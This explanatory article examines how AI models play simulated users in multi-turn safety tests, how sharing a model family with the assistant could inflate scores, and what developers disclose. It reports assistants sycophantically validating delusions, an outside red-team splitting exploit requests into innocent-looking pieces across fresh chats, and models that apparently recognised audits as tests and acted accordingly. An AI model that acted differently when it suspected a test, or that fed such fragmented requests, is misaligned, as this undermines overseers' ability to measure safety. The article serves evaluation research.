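# Shared blind spots when one model family plays both user and assistant in safety evaluations

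## How an AI model comes to play the user in a safety test

Developers of AI assistants like ChatGPT and Claude test them for unsafe behaviour, such as helping someone plan a crime, agreeing with a delusion, or responding badly to someone who talks about suicide. The simplest test sends the assistant one prompt and grades the reply. Other tests run a whole conversation, often without any human in it. A second AI model writes the user's messages from a description of a person, and a third model usually grades the result. Here, the assistant is the model under test, the simulated user is the model that writes the user's messages, and the judge is whoever grades the conversation, model or human. The safety score is the share of test conversations in which the assistant behaves acceptably throughout.

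Sometimes the simulated user and the assistant come from the same developer. Such models belong to one model family, meaning that they share training data, training methods or a common ancestor. They may also share blind spots, which could give the assistant a higher score than it would get with the people the simulated user stands for. It is hard to establish whether a shared family has this effect, because simulated users also differ from people in ways unrelated to model family.

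### Failures that take several turns

Assistants often respond well at first but fail later in a conversation. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI gives the example of a user who talks about suicide. ChatGPT may rightly suggest a hotline at the first mention, yet much later in a long exchange it may give a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. ChatGPT would pass a single-prompt test with the hotline reply, because the test ends before the later failure can occur.

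*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how many failures a test misses when it stops after one exchange. The study tested ten models on 1,300 scenarios in which the model played a friend or partner and a simulated user tried to draw out one harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. On average, the models failed in 9.80% of one-exchange conversations and 28.14% of seven-exchange conversations. The first reply was acceptable in 83.58% of the seven-exchange conversations that failed. Part of the increase occurs because a model that replies seven times has more chances to fail, but a companion app replies far more than seven times to a person who talks to it all evening.

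Some failures cannot happen in a first reply. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The most common failure was abandoning a well-supported position because the user insisted, which an assistant can do only after it has stated a position. Of the failures the study's judge cited, 94% came after the first reply. An even spread over the five replies would have put 80% there, so the excess was 14 percentage points.

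Each reply also shapes the next message. *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who believes the neighbours are watching him. The chatbot validates the belief, so he feels understood and shares a more elaborate version. The chatbot validates that too, and his conviction grows stronger. Across 810 simulated mental-health conversations with nine chatbots, concerning behaviour tended to increase with each turn, most steeply when the simulated user showed signs of mania or psychosis. In a less common pattern, risk rose and then fell as the chatbot recovered.

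A model's rank on single prompts is therefore only a rough guide to its rank in conversation. In *Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (2026), the two sets of scores correlated at 0.73, but DeepSeek-V2-Lite came third on single prompts and eighth in conversations. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports single-prompt and conversation results separately.

### Why testers replace people

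In some studies, people write the user's messages. For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) paid 107 online workers $20 an hour to hold 909 conversations about mathematics problems and writing tasks. The conversations took more than 20 minutes each and cost about $10,000 in total, or about $11 each. The simulated version cost less than 3% as much. At $11 each, the 52,000 conversations that Liao and colleagues attempted would have cost over half a million dollars, though many of those were shorter and would have cost less.

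Human tests are also hard to repeat. When pairs of Dou's workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% of the pairs rated the interaction differently. A developer comparing this month's model with last month's would need the same users in the same mood. Simulated tests are easier to repeat. Pulipaka and colleagues use the same 500 scenarios, simulated user and judge for every new assistant. Results still vary because models word things differently from run to run, and reruns changed the sycophancy failure rates they measured by three to five percentage points.

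Another reason to have a model play the user is that the role can distress people. Testing an assistant for harmful behaviour means spending hours acting as someone who intends harm or is in despair, and reading the replies. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) collects testers' reports of guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance. It argues that acting the part adds a burden that content moderators, who mostly read and watch, do not carry. The evidence is thin. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research on the psychological effects, and testers in one Anthropic study felt positively about the work. Even so, a model can play a suicidal teenager thousands of times, which spares people from doing it.

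### The test loop

A test begins with a scenario and a persona. Pulipaka and colleagues give their simulated user a plan for the conversation, a profile of the person, and a texting style so that users do not all sound alike. Models usually write these briefs too. In Liao's test, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the personas, the companion characters and the scenarios, so the test reflected one model's idea of what people bring to a companion even before the conversations began.

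The simulated user then writes an opening message, the assistant replies, and the simulated user writes its next message in response to that reply. Dou and colleagues set this out formally. In simplified notation, the simulated user $U$ produces its message $m_t$ at turn $t$ according to

$$m_t \sim U(b, s, h_{t-1})$$

where $b$ is the information in its brief, $s$ its writing style and $h_{t-1}$ the conversation so far. The sign $\sim$ means that chance plays a part, so the same inputs can yield different messages. The assistant $A$ then gives its answer $r_t$:

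$$r_t \sim A(k, h_{t-1}, m_t)$$

where $k$ is whatever information the assistant has of its own. The two models share the history and nothing else. Because that history contains the assistant's earlier replies, the assistant partly determines the user it will face next, which a fixed list of prompts cannot reproduce.

These studies limit how long a conversation can run. Liao and colleagues stop at one, three, five or seven exchanges, and Pulipaka and colleagues always stop at five. Weilnhammer and colleagues set a limit of ten but let the simulated user stop sooner if it judges the audit complete; the median conversation lasted eight exchanges. People stop for other reasons, such as getting what they came for or losing patience, and may close the window without a word.

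The judge grades last. What each role has in front of it differs from test to test, but the pattern is the same:

| Test | Simulated user | Assistant | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Persona, scenario, the harmful behaviour to provoke, instructions to apply pressure | Description of the companion it plays, conversation so far | Finished conversation, the harmful behaviour to look for |
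| Pulipaka and colleagues | Plan, profile, texting style, conversation so far | A general system prompt, conversation so far | Finished conversation, ten rules |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Brief on the user's vulnerability and aims, conversation so far | Conversation so far | Finished conversation, 39 dimensions to score turn by turn and overall |

The simulated user in the last of these can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach, whereas no human user can erase earlier turns from an assistant's memory.

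Grading rules affect the score. Liao's judge marks a conversation unsafe if the assistant shows the harmful behaviour at any point. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card or safety document that accompanies a model, reports conversational tests in which the judge grades every reply and the score is the share of acceptable replies. That share looks better than the share of conversations with no failures. If 98% of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, only about 90% of five-reply conversations have no failures.

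### One worried father, played twice

An invented case shows where a simulated user can behave differently from a person. A tester writes a brief about a tired, frightened father at three in the morning. His four-year-old's fever has come back, and he wants to give another dose of paracetamol. He also gave the boy a cold syrup at bedtime and hasn't realised that it contains paracetamol too.

A real father plays the user first. He asks whether his son can have more paracetamol. The assistant asks when the last dose was and whether the boy has had any other medicine. The father types, "few hours ago. hes burning up can i give it or not". He has answered only the first question, and the assistant, which knows about only one dose, tells him to go ahead. A judge who has the brief marks the conversation unsafe.

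In the second run, a model plays the father. The opening message and the assistant's question are much the same. The simulated father replies that the last dose was about five hours ago, that the boy also had a syrup for colds at bedtime, and that the syrup may contain paracetamol too. The assistant tells him to hold off on another dose and ring a pharmacist or an out-of-hours doctor, and the judge marks the conversation safe. The assistant is the same in both runs, which diverge at the user's second message, when the model supplies the crucial fact that the person left out.

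### Three suspected causes of inflated scores

The simulated father's fault is implicit cooperation, meaning that he makes the assistant's task easy without being told to. Developers train assistant models to give complete, orderly answers, and the models seem to keep this habit when they play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found in *Flipping the Dialogue* that better assistants made worse simulated users. When they replaced a prompted assistant model in the user role with one trained on real users' messages, GPT-4o's success rate on coding and mathematics tasks fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Those tasks test competence, and safety scores may not fall as far. But an assistant that depends on the user to volunteer a missing fact will be less safe with users who don't mention it.

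Shared priors are harder to spot. Suppose the real father measures the medicine with a kitchen spoon, or uses drops left over from the boy's baby sister, which come in a different strength. A model playing him may never mention the spoon or the drops, because it assumes that a parent giving a child medicine has a label and a measuring syringe. If the assistant assumes the same and never asks, the conversation goes smoothly and the judge finds nothing to mark down, even though the assistant would have mishandled these details if the user had raised them. Kinship between the two models seems most likely to matter for this cause, since related models share more assumptions.

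The remaining possible problem is unrealistic resistance. A simulated user can push back, refuse to disclose information, persist or leave the conversation too readily, too reluctantly or at the wrong time. If a simulated father accepts the first "please wait", the test is too easy for the assistant. If he pushes hard at the second message and gives up by the fourth, the test doesn't cover a parent who stays calm for ten messages and then loses his temper.

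A simulated user that resists too much has the opposite effect and makes the assistant look worse than it is. This may have happened in OpenAI's tests in August 2026. In simulated self-harm conversations with deliberately adversarial users, the new GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 90.1% of the time, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. Yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new model with real users online. The simulated users may have pushed in ways that people seldom do. The online trial may also not have been sensitive enough to detect a rare failure. OpenAI had not yet explained the discrepancy when it published the figures.

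### General simulator error and the family effect

All three causes can operate between unrelated models. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) gathers earlier findings which suggest that models trained to follow instructions fall back on similar assistant-like language even when given a persona. If every available simulated user is too obliging, every assistant's score rises, whether a Claude model or a Gemini model plays the father. This is general simulator error, the gap between simulated users and people that remains whichever family supplies the user. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) report a similar effect in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*, where using a prompted frontier model as the user raised the scores of all the companion systems tested but barely changed their ranking.

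The family effect is the change in score that comes from the simulated user and the assistant belonging to the same model family, after accounting for how strong each assistant is and how demanding each simulated user is. A tester can remove this effect by using a simulated user from another developer (a cross-family pairing). This doesn't correct general simulator error, for which the tester would need a more lifelike user.

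A high score in a same-family pairing may mean that the assistant is safe or that the simulated user was easy for it to handle. In the mental-health tests by Weilnhammer and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the user throughout and also received the best safety score of the nine assistants. Because every assistant faced the same simulated user, it is unclear from the scores whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest model or had an easier time with a copy of itself.

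Telling them apart takes a crossed design, which runs every assistant against every simulated user. Liao and colleagues ran a small one to choose the simulated user for their main test, with 130 scenarios for each pairing. The figures are the percentages of conversations in which the assistant failed:

| Simulated user | Assistant: Gemini 3.8 Flash | Assistant: GPT-5.6 Luna | Assistant: GPT-4o mini | All three assistants |
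|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.98 | 3.10 | 46.09 | 18.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.69 | 1.54 | 36.72 | 15.21 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6.20 | 6.92 | 23.08 | 12.08 |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.85 | 0.00 | 11.54 | 5.13 |

The last column shows that the choice of user matters by itself. The same assistants failed more than three times as often with Gemini 3.8 Flash playing the user as with GPT-4o mini. In three cells, one model writes both sides, and these self-play results show no consistent pattern. GPT-4o mini failed least often against itself, but it was also the mildest user for the other assistants, so this is not clear evidence of a family effect. GPT-5.6 Luna failed most often against itself, the reverse of what shared blind spots would predict. Gemini 3.8 Flash did slightly better against itself than against its older relative, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The counts are also small. GPT-5.6 Luna's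 6.92% is nine failed conversations, compared with four when Gemini 3.8 Flash played the user.

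## What developers disclose about who plays the user

Liao and colleagues named all four models they tried as simulated users and published the failure rate for each. Developers disclose less about their pre-release tests, and some disclose much less than others.

### Claude as the user in Anthropic's conversation tests

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, identifies the model that plays the user as Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. (Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards.) For each test, the company's policy experts specify the user's persona, objectives and tactics, and Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages to fit. A grader checks the conversation against a rubric for that area of risk, and the assistant passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout. The user and the assistant are different Claude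 models, so this is a same-family pairing but not self-play.

The experts specify what the user wants, leaving Opus 4.6 to determine how the user goes about getting it. An expert's brief for the father of the feverish boy could specify that the boy had already had a cold syrup. Unless the brief also said when the father should mention the syrup, Opus 4.6 would determine the timing, and the outcome of the invented case depended on that timing.

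Timing matters just as much in the suite on influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion) that Anthropic introduced with this card. Its 16 scenarios include inventing networks of fictitious citizens to post on live platforms, adapting a state's narrative for a new audience, and profiling dissidents. Many of the requests look like ordinary work, such as debugging code or editing copy, and the simulated user gradually reveals the deceptive purpose. The grader counts even partial help as harmful. A user who reveals the purpose early gives the assistant a reason to refuse before it has done much, whereas a real propagandist might never reveal it. The score therefore depends partly on when Opus 4.6, playing the propagandist, reveals the purpose.

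Anthropic generates 160 conversations, ten from each of 16 scenarios. Each set of ten shares a persona and a plan, so the suite covers at most 16 personas, and it can detect only fairly large differences between models.

Anthropic runs its conversation tests both through the API, which other companies use to build on the model, and in the consumer app claude.ai. The API tests use no system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation), while the claude.ai system prompt includes safety instructions. The figures below are the percentages of conversations in which the assistant behaved appropriately throughout. Mythos 5 has no claude.ai scores because Anthropic doesn't offer it there.

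| Assistant | Child safety, API | Child safety, claude.ai | Suicide and self-harm, API | Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84 | 100 | 60 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 86 | 99 | 69 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88 | 96 | 63 | 90 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88 | 98 | 58 | 100 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 89 | n/a | 54 | n/a |

The low API scores suggest that Claude does not always play an easy user. On single prompts about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 gave a harmless reply 99.30% of the time, but it failed in 40% of the conversations with a Claude-written user. In the child-safety conversations, it sometimes accepted an academic or protective reason for a request and then gave specifics about grooming tactics.

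The 100% on claude.ai is harder to interpret. An assistant could get that result because it is safe with every kind of user, or because the simulated user never tries the approaches that would elicit unsafe responses.

Anthropic doesn't say how many conversations these scores are based on, but it gives margins of error. For Fable 5.1 on the API, the margins are 6 percentage points in child safety and 14 in suicide and self-harm. If these are ordinary 95% intervals and the conversations are independent, the margins imply roughly 140 and 50 conversations, respectively.

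Anthropic's policy experts also read transcripts. They found that the model sometimes helped before establishing what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. By reading transcripts, experts can correct an incorrect grade, but they can't learn how the assistant would have handled a message that Opus 4.6 never wrote. Anthropic reports no scores from a second simulated user for these suites.

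Anthropic does use outside testers for cybersecurity, and they found tactics that a user in a single conversation can't try. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. In ten sessions, its testers split a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and never told the model what the pieces were for. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, after a less capable model had supplied the crucial steps. In one of the four, the testers had spread the work over several fresh conversations. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help, so the added danger may be small. But a test that grades one conversation at a time would have missed the tactic.

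### An audit with Claude in all three roles

The same card reports a much larger test, an automated behavioural audit. An investigator model works from about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten, and conducts about 4,100 sessions with each model under test. It writes the user's messages and sets up the rest of the environment, including the system prompt, the assistant's tools and often the tools' results. It can rewind and try again, so one session may contain dozens of conversations. A judge then scores the assistant on several dozen dimensions.

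For the Mythos 5.1 audit, Anthropic used two investigators, Claude Mythos 5 and a "helpful-only" variant of it that lacks the usual safeguards. Mythos 5 was also the judge. Claude models therefore played the user, set up the scenario, answered as the assistant and graded the result. The helpful-only variant probably plays a malicious user more convincingly, since it is less reluctant to make harmful requests. But it presumably learned from much the same data as the ordinary version, so it would share many of the same assumptions.

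Anthropic lists seven potential blind spots in the audit, including unrealistic scenarios, limited coverage of very long conversations and a preponderance of English. The list does not include the use of related models as investigator, assistant and judge. Anthropic also advises using the scores mainly to compare models, because their absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios. Comparing models would also cancel out a family effect, but only if the effect were equally large for every model. Mythos 5 was one of the models compared, and if it faced the same investigators as the others, its results came partly from self-play. It still did worse than Mythos 5.1 on overall misaligned behaviour, so any advantage from self-play was not enough to put it ahead.

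Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic reports testing whether a helpful-only version of the new model could run an influence campaign. The model scored in the range associated with a higher tier of risk, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test had reached its ceiling and partly because the campaign's targets were simulated. The use of simulated targets is an equally good reason to doubt reassuring scores.

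The audit continued with Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which criticizes their system card, quotes its finding that in 43% of the audit transcripts, readings of the model's internal activity indicated that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. As cheema points out, the 43% figure doesn't show whether the choices became safer or by how much. An unconvincing simulated user could reveal a test, but so could an implausible scenario, even with a person typing.

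### OpenAI's adversarial users

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports tests of conversations about mental health, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and self-harm. OpenAI describes the simulated users as "realistic, yet adversarial", and each conversation develops in response to the assistant's replies. The score is the percentage of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies.

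| Assistant | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.1 | 95.3 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98.5 | 97.6 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.9 | 95.7 | 90.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.0 | 91.5 | 86.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.7 |

OpenAI doesn't name the model that plays the user in these tests. It may well be one of OpenAI's own, but the benchmark's description doesn't establish that. The description also omits the number and length of the conversations and the identity of the grader. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI does name GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor that reads other models' reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol as the model used to distinguish real coding sessions from simulated ones. For its test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its refusals, OpenAI says that the attack strategies came from internal exercises but doesn't name the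 attacker.

These scores are hard to compare with Anthropic's without knowing how long the conversations were. If failures are independent, an assistant with Sol's score of 85.6% would get through a three-reply conversation without a failure 63% of the time, and a ten-reply conversation 21% of the time. Fable 5.1's 60% on suicide and self-harm, which counts whole conversations, could therefore be better or worse than Sol's 85.6%. The two companies also use different scenarios and grading rules.

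OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled poorly, and cautions that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Choosing hard cases lowers scores, whereas a shared blind spot would raise them. But it doesn't remove blind spots, because a developer can only build tests around failures it has already noticed. If the cases came from an older model's mistakes, they could also make that model look worse compared with its successors.

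Comparisons over time have a similar weakness. In August, OpenAI reported a score of 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated self-harm conversations, compared with 85.6% in July. In the July card, OpenAI warns that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from different documents are generally not comparable. A new simulated user could also change the score, and readers who don't know which model played the user in July can't check whether OpenAI replaced it.

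OpenAI also tests new models without a simulated user by having them rewrite the last reply in real ChatGPT conversations. This keeps the user's own words, but the test ends before the user can respond to the new reply.

### Petri's auditor, target and judge

Outside researchers can run an audit much like Anthropic's with Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. Anthropic warned at the time that using current AI systems as auditors imposes "some fundamental limits" on the tests, but it has still used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. It later handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation nonprofit.

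Petri's auditor plays the user and also sets up the scenario. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* gives the example of a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it. The tester gives the auditor a short "seed instruction" to play this person and see whether the assistant will support irrational or destructive plans. The auditor then plans the scenario, writes a system prompt for the assistant, invents any tools it needs, and sends the first message. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada.

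The assistant, which Petri's documentation calls the target, receives only the system prompt, the messages and the tools, not the seed instruction or the auditor's plan. After each reply, the auditor decides what the user says next and what any tools return. If the assistant urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try a softer approach, such as asking for ideas for a spontaneous road trip without mentioning the savings. The auditor keeps a full record of the discarded branch, which the assistant can't access, and this makes it a more methodical opponent than most people would be.

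The judge reads the whole transcript, including the discarded branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on each dimension, citing particular messages. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 built-in dimensions and more than 170 seeds, with up to 30 turns for each. The judge also scores the audit itself, including whether the scenario was realistic and whether the auditor got stuck in a loop. Meridian Labs advises checking those scores before trusting the rest. This should catch a clumsy auditor, but it will help less with a false assumption that the auditor and the judge share, because the judge will rate a scenario built on it as realistic.

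Petri has no default models, so whoever runs it must choose an auditor to play the user, a target and a judge. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* recommends a strong reasoning model as the auditor and the strongest available model as the judge. Its guidance covers ability, cost and the length of text a model can handle, but doesn't mention model family. In the basic example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 audits OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6 judges, so the user shares a model family with the judge but not with the assistant. Another example uses the same auditor on six targets, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 itself. Anyone who copied that script would be comparing three cross-family pairings with two same-family pairings and one case of self-play.

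Anthropic mixed model families in its published comparison of its own models with competitors'. *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran every target on 181 seeds with two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1, producing 362 transcripts per target. Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged every transcript. According to *Petri*, an independent web summary of the tool, Anthropic did the same for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as the auditors. But it used only Claude models as investigators and judge in the larger audit of Mythos 5.1. One practical reason may be that a developer has helpful-only versions of its own models but not of anyone else's.

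Using two auditors reduces a family effect but does not remove it. If a related auditor lowered a target's misbehaviour score by 0.04 on Petri's scale from 0 to 1, a Claude target's average would fall by 0.02, because only one of its two auditors is related to it. A GPT target's average would fall by the same amount, while the scores of Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are related to neither auditor, would not change. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 performed best in Anthropic's comparison. They may have been the safest models, but they also belonged to the only two families represented among the auditors.

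### One user or several

CompanionSafe, the companion-chatbot benchmark by Liao and colleagues, also hides the purpose of the test from the assistant. Its most useful part for interpreting developers' scores is a small preliminary trial in which changing the simulated user more than tripled the same assistants' failure rate. Developers report no such comparison for Fable 5.1's 84% in child safety or Sol's 85.6% in self-harm.

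Anthropic's documents show that it routinely tests Claude against Claude, in thousands of sessions. Readers can't tell whether the pairing changes the scores, because the documents don't score any assistant separately with a related model and an unrelated model playing the user. Anthropic could make a first estimate from the Petri 2.0 transcripts, in which a Claude auditor and a GPT auditor each tested every target on the same seeds. It has published only the average of the two auditors' scores and would need to report them separately.

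## How a shared blind spot would change a safety score

Testing the same assistant with a Claude auditor and then a GPT auditor in the user role would show whether the choice of user affects its safety score. Interpreting a difference between the two scores takes some arithmetic, because each score depends on both the assistant's weaknesses and how often the user exposes them.

In the shortest possible conversation, the user makes one conversational move and the assistant either handles it safely or fails. Let $p(m)$ be how often people make move $m$, $q(m)$ how often the simulated user makes it, and $f(m)$ how often the assistant fails on it. The true failure rate and the measured one are

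$$F_{\text{true}} = \sum_m p(m)\,f(m), \qquad F_{\text{test}} = \sum_m q(m)\,f(m)$$

and the bias is the difference between them:

$$F_{\text{test}} - F_{\text{true}} = \sum_m \big[q(m) - p(m)\big]\,f(m)$$

If the bias is negative, the test finds too few failures and the safety score is inflated.

An unrealistic simulated user does not always bias the score. $p$ and $q$ each sum to 1, so the differences between them sum to zero. The bias is therefore zero if the assistant fails equally often on every move, however oddly the simulated user behaves. A shared blind spot, like the kitchen spoon that neither model brings up, does cause bias, because $q$ is low exactly where $f$ is high.

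### An invented test with three moves

Suppose an assistant answers parents' questions about children's medicines. Direct parents give all the relevant facts with the question, gradual parents reveal them one at a time, and oblique parents mention the crucial fact only in passing, in words that hide its importance, such as "he's had his bedtime syrup". Suppose also that the assistant handles direct parents well and oblique ones badly.

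| Move | Assistant's failure rate | People | Same-family user | Cross-family user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Gradual | 5% | 30% | 19% | 5% |
| Oblique | 30% | 20% | 1% | 15% |
| **Safety score** | | **92.0%** | **97.95%** | **94.45%** |

With people as users, the assistant fails in $0.50 \times 0.01 + 0.30 \times 0.05 + 0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.08$ of conversations, so its true safety score is 92.0%. With the same-family user, it scores 97.95%, which is 5.95 percentage points too high. The missing oblique moves account for 5.7 of those points, and the shortage of gradual moves adds 0.55. The surplus of direct moves reduces the inflation by 0.3 points, since the assistant occasionally gives even direct parents a bad answer.

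The cross-family user also makes the score too high, by 2.45 points, which is general simulator error. The remaining 3.5 points of the same-family user's excess are the family effect, provided that the two simulated users would be equally demanding with assistants unrelated to both.

The two simulated users are equally unlike people overall. A tester would have to change the move in 30% of either one's conversations to make it match people. A general measure of human likeness could therefore give them the same rating, even though one inflates the score more than twice as much as the other.

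A tester who knew how often people make each move could correct the score by reweighting the results, but only if the test contained enough of each move to estimate how often the assistant fails on it. If the same-family user held 160 conversations, the number in Anthropic's influence-operations suite, only one or two would be oblique on average, and about one run in five would have none. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the simulator must give some probability to everything that people do. Reweighting can't recover a move that never occurs. Reweighting also assumes that the assistant fails equally often whether a person or a model makes the move, which may be wrong if the assistant behaves more carefully when it suspects a test.

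A simulated user can also make the assistant look less safe than it is. One that made 30% direct, 20% gradual and 50% oblique moves would give the assistant a score of 83.7%, which is 8.3 points too low. If that user came from another model family, its score would be further from the true value than the same-family score of 97.95%, so using an unrelated model does not guarantee a more accurate score.

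### When each reply changes the next message

In a longer conversation, each move also depends on the history $h_{t-1}$. For any particular conversation, the ratio of its probability in the test to its probability with people is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{q(m_t \mid h_{t-1})}{p(m_t \mid h_{t-1})}$$

The assistant's replies cancel in the ratio because the same assistant answers in both cases. Tennenholtz and colleagues use the inverse of this product to isolate the simulator's error at each turn.

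A small error in the simulated user's behavior can cause a large error in the measured failure rate, because probabilities multiply across messages. Suppose an assistant fails only when a user plays down a symptom in five messages in a row. If real users have an 80% chance of playing it down in each message, 33% of them reach the failure. If the simulated user has a 70% chance, only 17% of its conversations reach it, so the measured failure rate is about half the real one.

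The simulated user's errors can also cancel out. Suppose 20% of people start to play down a symptom and 30% of those persist, while the simulated user starts in 10% of conversations and persists in 60% of those. Both persist in 6% of all conversations, so the score is right for an assistant that fails only once the user persists. For an assistant that fails at the first such message, the true failure rate would be 20% but the measured rate would be 10%. The same simulated user can therefore produce an accurate score for one assistant and a lenient score for another, so it is risky to assume that its errors cancel out when assistants are compared.

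Tennenholtz and colleagues found that simulated shoppers differed more from real ones in longer conversations. They trained the simulators on people's conversations with nine shopping assistants, then paired them with four assistants that were not in the training data. Real shoppers wrote 11.7 words per message to a terse assistant. A simulator built in the standard way wrote 25.4, and it expressed negative feelings more than twice as often as people did. Across all four assistants, the variance in how much it wrote was 1.76 times the human figure in two-turn conversations and 7.19 times in conversations of six turns or more. The growing error was in word counts, which are very different from safety failures.

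The cause was a label that an annotating model attached to each training conversation after reading all of it. If the old assistant was unhelpful, the label might describe a frustrated user. A simulator trained on that label still acts frustrated even when a new assistant gives perfect answers, so the old assistant's faults affect the new assistant's test. The best alternative simulator tracked the user's state turn by turn and had access to the new assistant's instructions. Its variance stayed within 7% of the human figure.

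### Separating kinship from strength and difficulty

The invented test attributed 3.5 points to kinship by assuming that the two simulated users were equally demanding. A real test has to establish this. Let $S_{au}$ be the safety score of assistant $a$ with simulated user $u$. A simple model of it is

$$S_{au} = \mu + \alpha_a + \beta_u + \gamma K_{au} + \varepsilon_{au}$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\alpha_a$ is higher for safer assistants, $\beta_u$ is higher for easier users, and $\varepsilon_{au}$ is chance variation. $K_{au}$ equals 1 when the two models belong to the same family and 0 otherwise. The family effect is $\gamma$, and a positive value means that related users give higher scores.

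A single same-family pairing yields one number, which could be high because of any of these terms. Testing the same assistant with a second user is not enough either. Leaving chance aside, the difference between assistant A's scores with user A and user B is $\gamma + \beta_A - \beta_B$, so user A could be a relative or just an easy user. Testing a second assistant with the same user leaves a similar ambiguity about which assistant is safer. But with all four combinations of two assistants and two users, the unwanted terms cancel:

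$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(S_{AA} + S_{BB}) - (S_{AB} + S_{BA})\big]$$

The first subscript is the assistant's model family and the second is the user's. In the example below, the hypothetical medicines assistant belongs to family A. Two possible sets of results for an assistant from family B lead to opposite conclusions.

| Assistant | User from family A | User from family B | Implied $\gamma$ |
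|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.95 | 94.45 | |
| B, first possibility | 95.00 | 91.50 | 0 |
| B, second possibility | 91.50 | 95.00 | 3.5 |

In the first possibility, every assistant does 3.5 points better with user A. In the second, each assistant does 3.5 points better with the user model from its own family. Assistant A's scores are the same in both cases.

This confusion has already affected research on AI judges. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge pairs of answers written by other models from those families. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, favouritism was 0.076 for both the Qwen and Yi judges. A more obvious measure subtracts a judge's average support for the other families from its support for its own. That measure made the Qwen judge look strongly biased, at 0.160, and the Yi judge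 unbiased, at −0.004, because it also reflects answer quality, and Qwen had written the strongest answers and Yi the weakest.

In that study, each judge divided a fixed amount of support between two answers, so no judge could be generous to both. A simulated user, however, can be easy for every assistant. The formula for $\gamma$ adds a correction for this by using both assistants as well as both users.

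Self-play may need its own term, because a model may be a different sort of user for an exact copy of itself than for an older model from the same developer. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for judges, estimating a judge's bias towards its own answers separately from its bias towards those of other models in its family. It also uses human ratings as a reference for quality. The equivalent for simulated users is a set of conversations with people. Without them, a crossed design can estimate $\gamma$ but not general simulator error. If every simulated user neglects oblique moves, all the scores rise together and the increase becomes part of $\mu$.

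The statistical model also assumes that strength and difficulty add up, which looks doubtful for adversarial tests. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one model tried to make another misbehave. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. Developers often test a new model with an older one from the same family, as Anthropic did when Claude Opus 4.6 played the user for Claude Fable 5.1. A high score might then come from the capability gap, and a tester whose statistical model left out that gap could mistake its effect for that of a shared family. Including older and newer models from each family would help separate the two effects.

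### Could a relative be a tougher tester?

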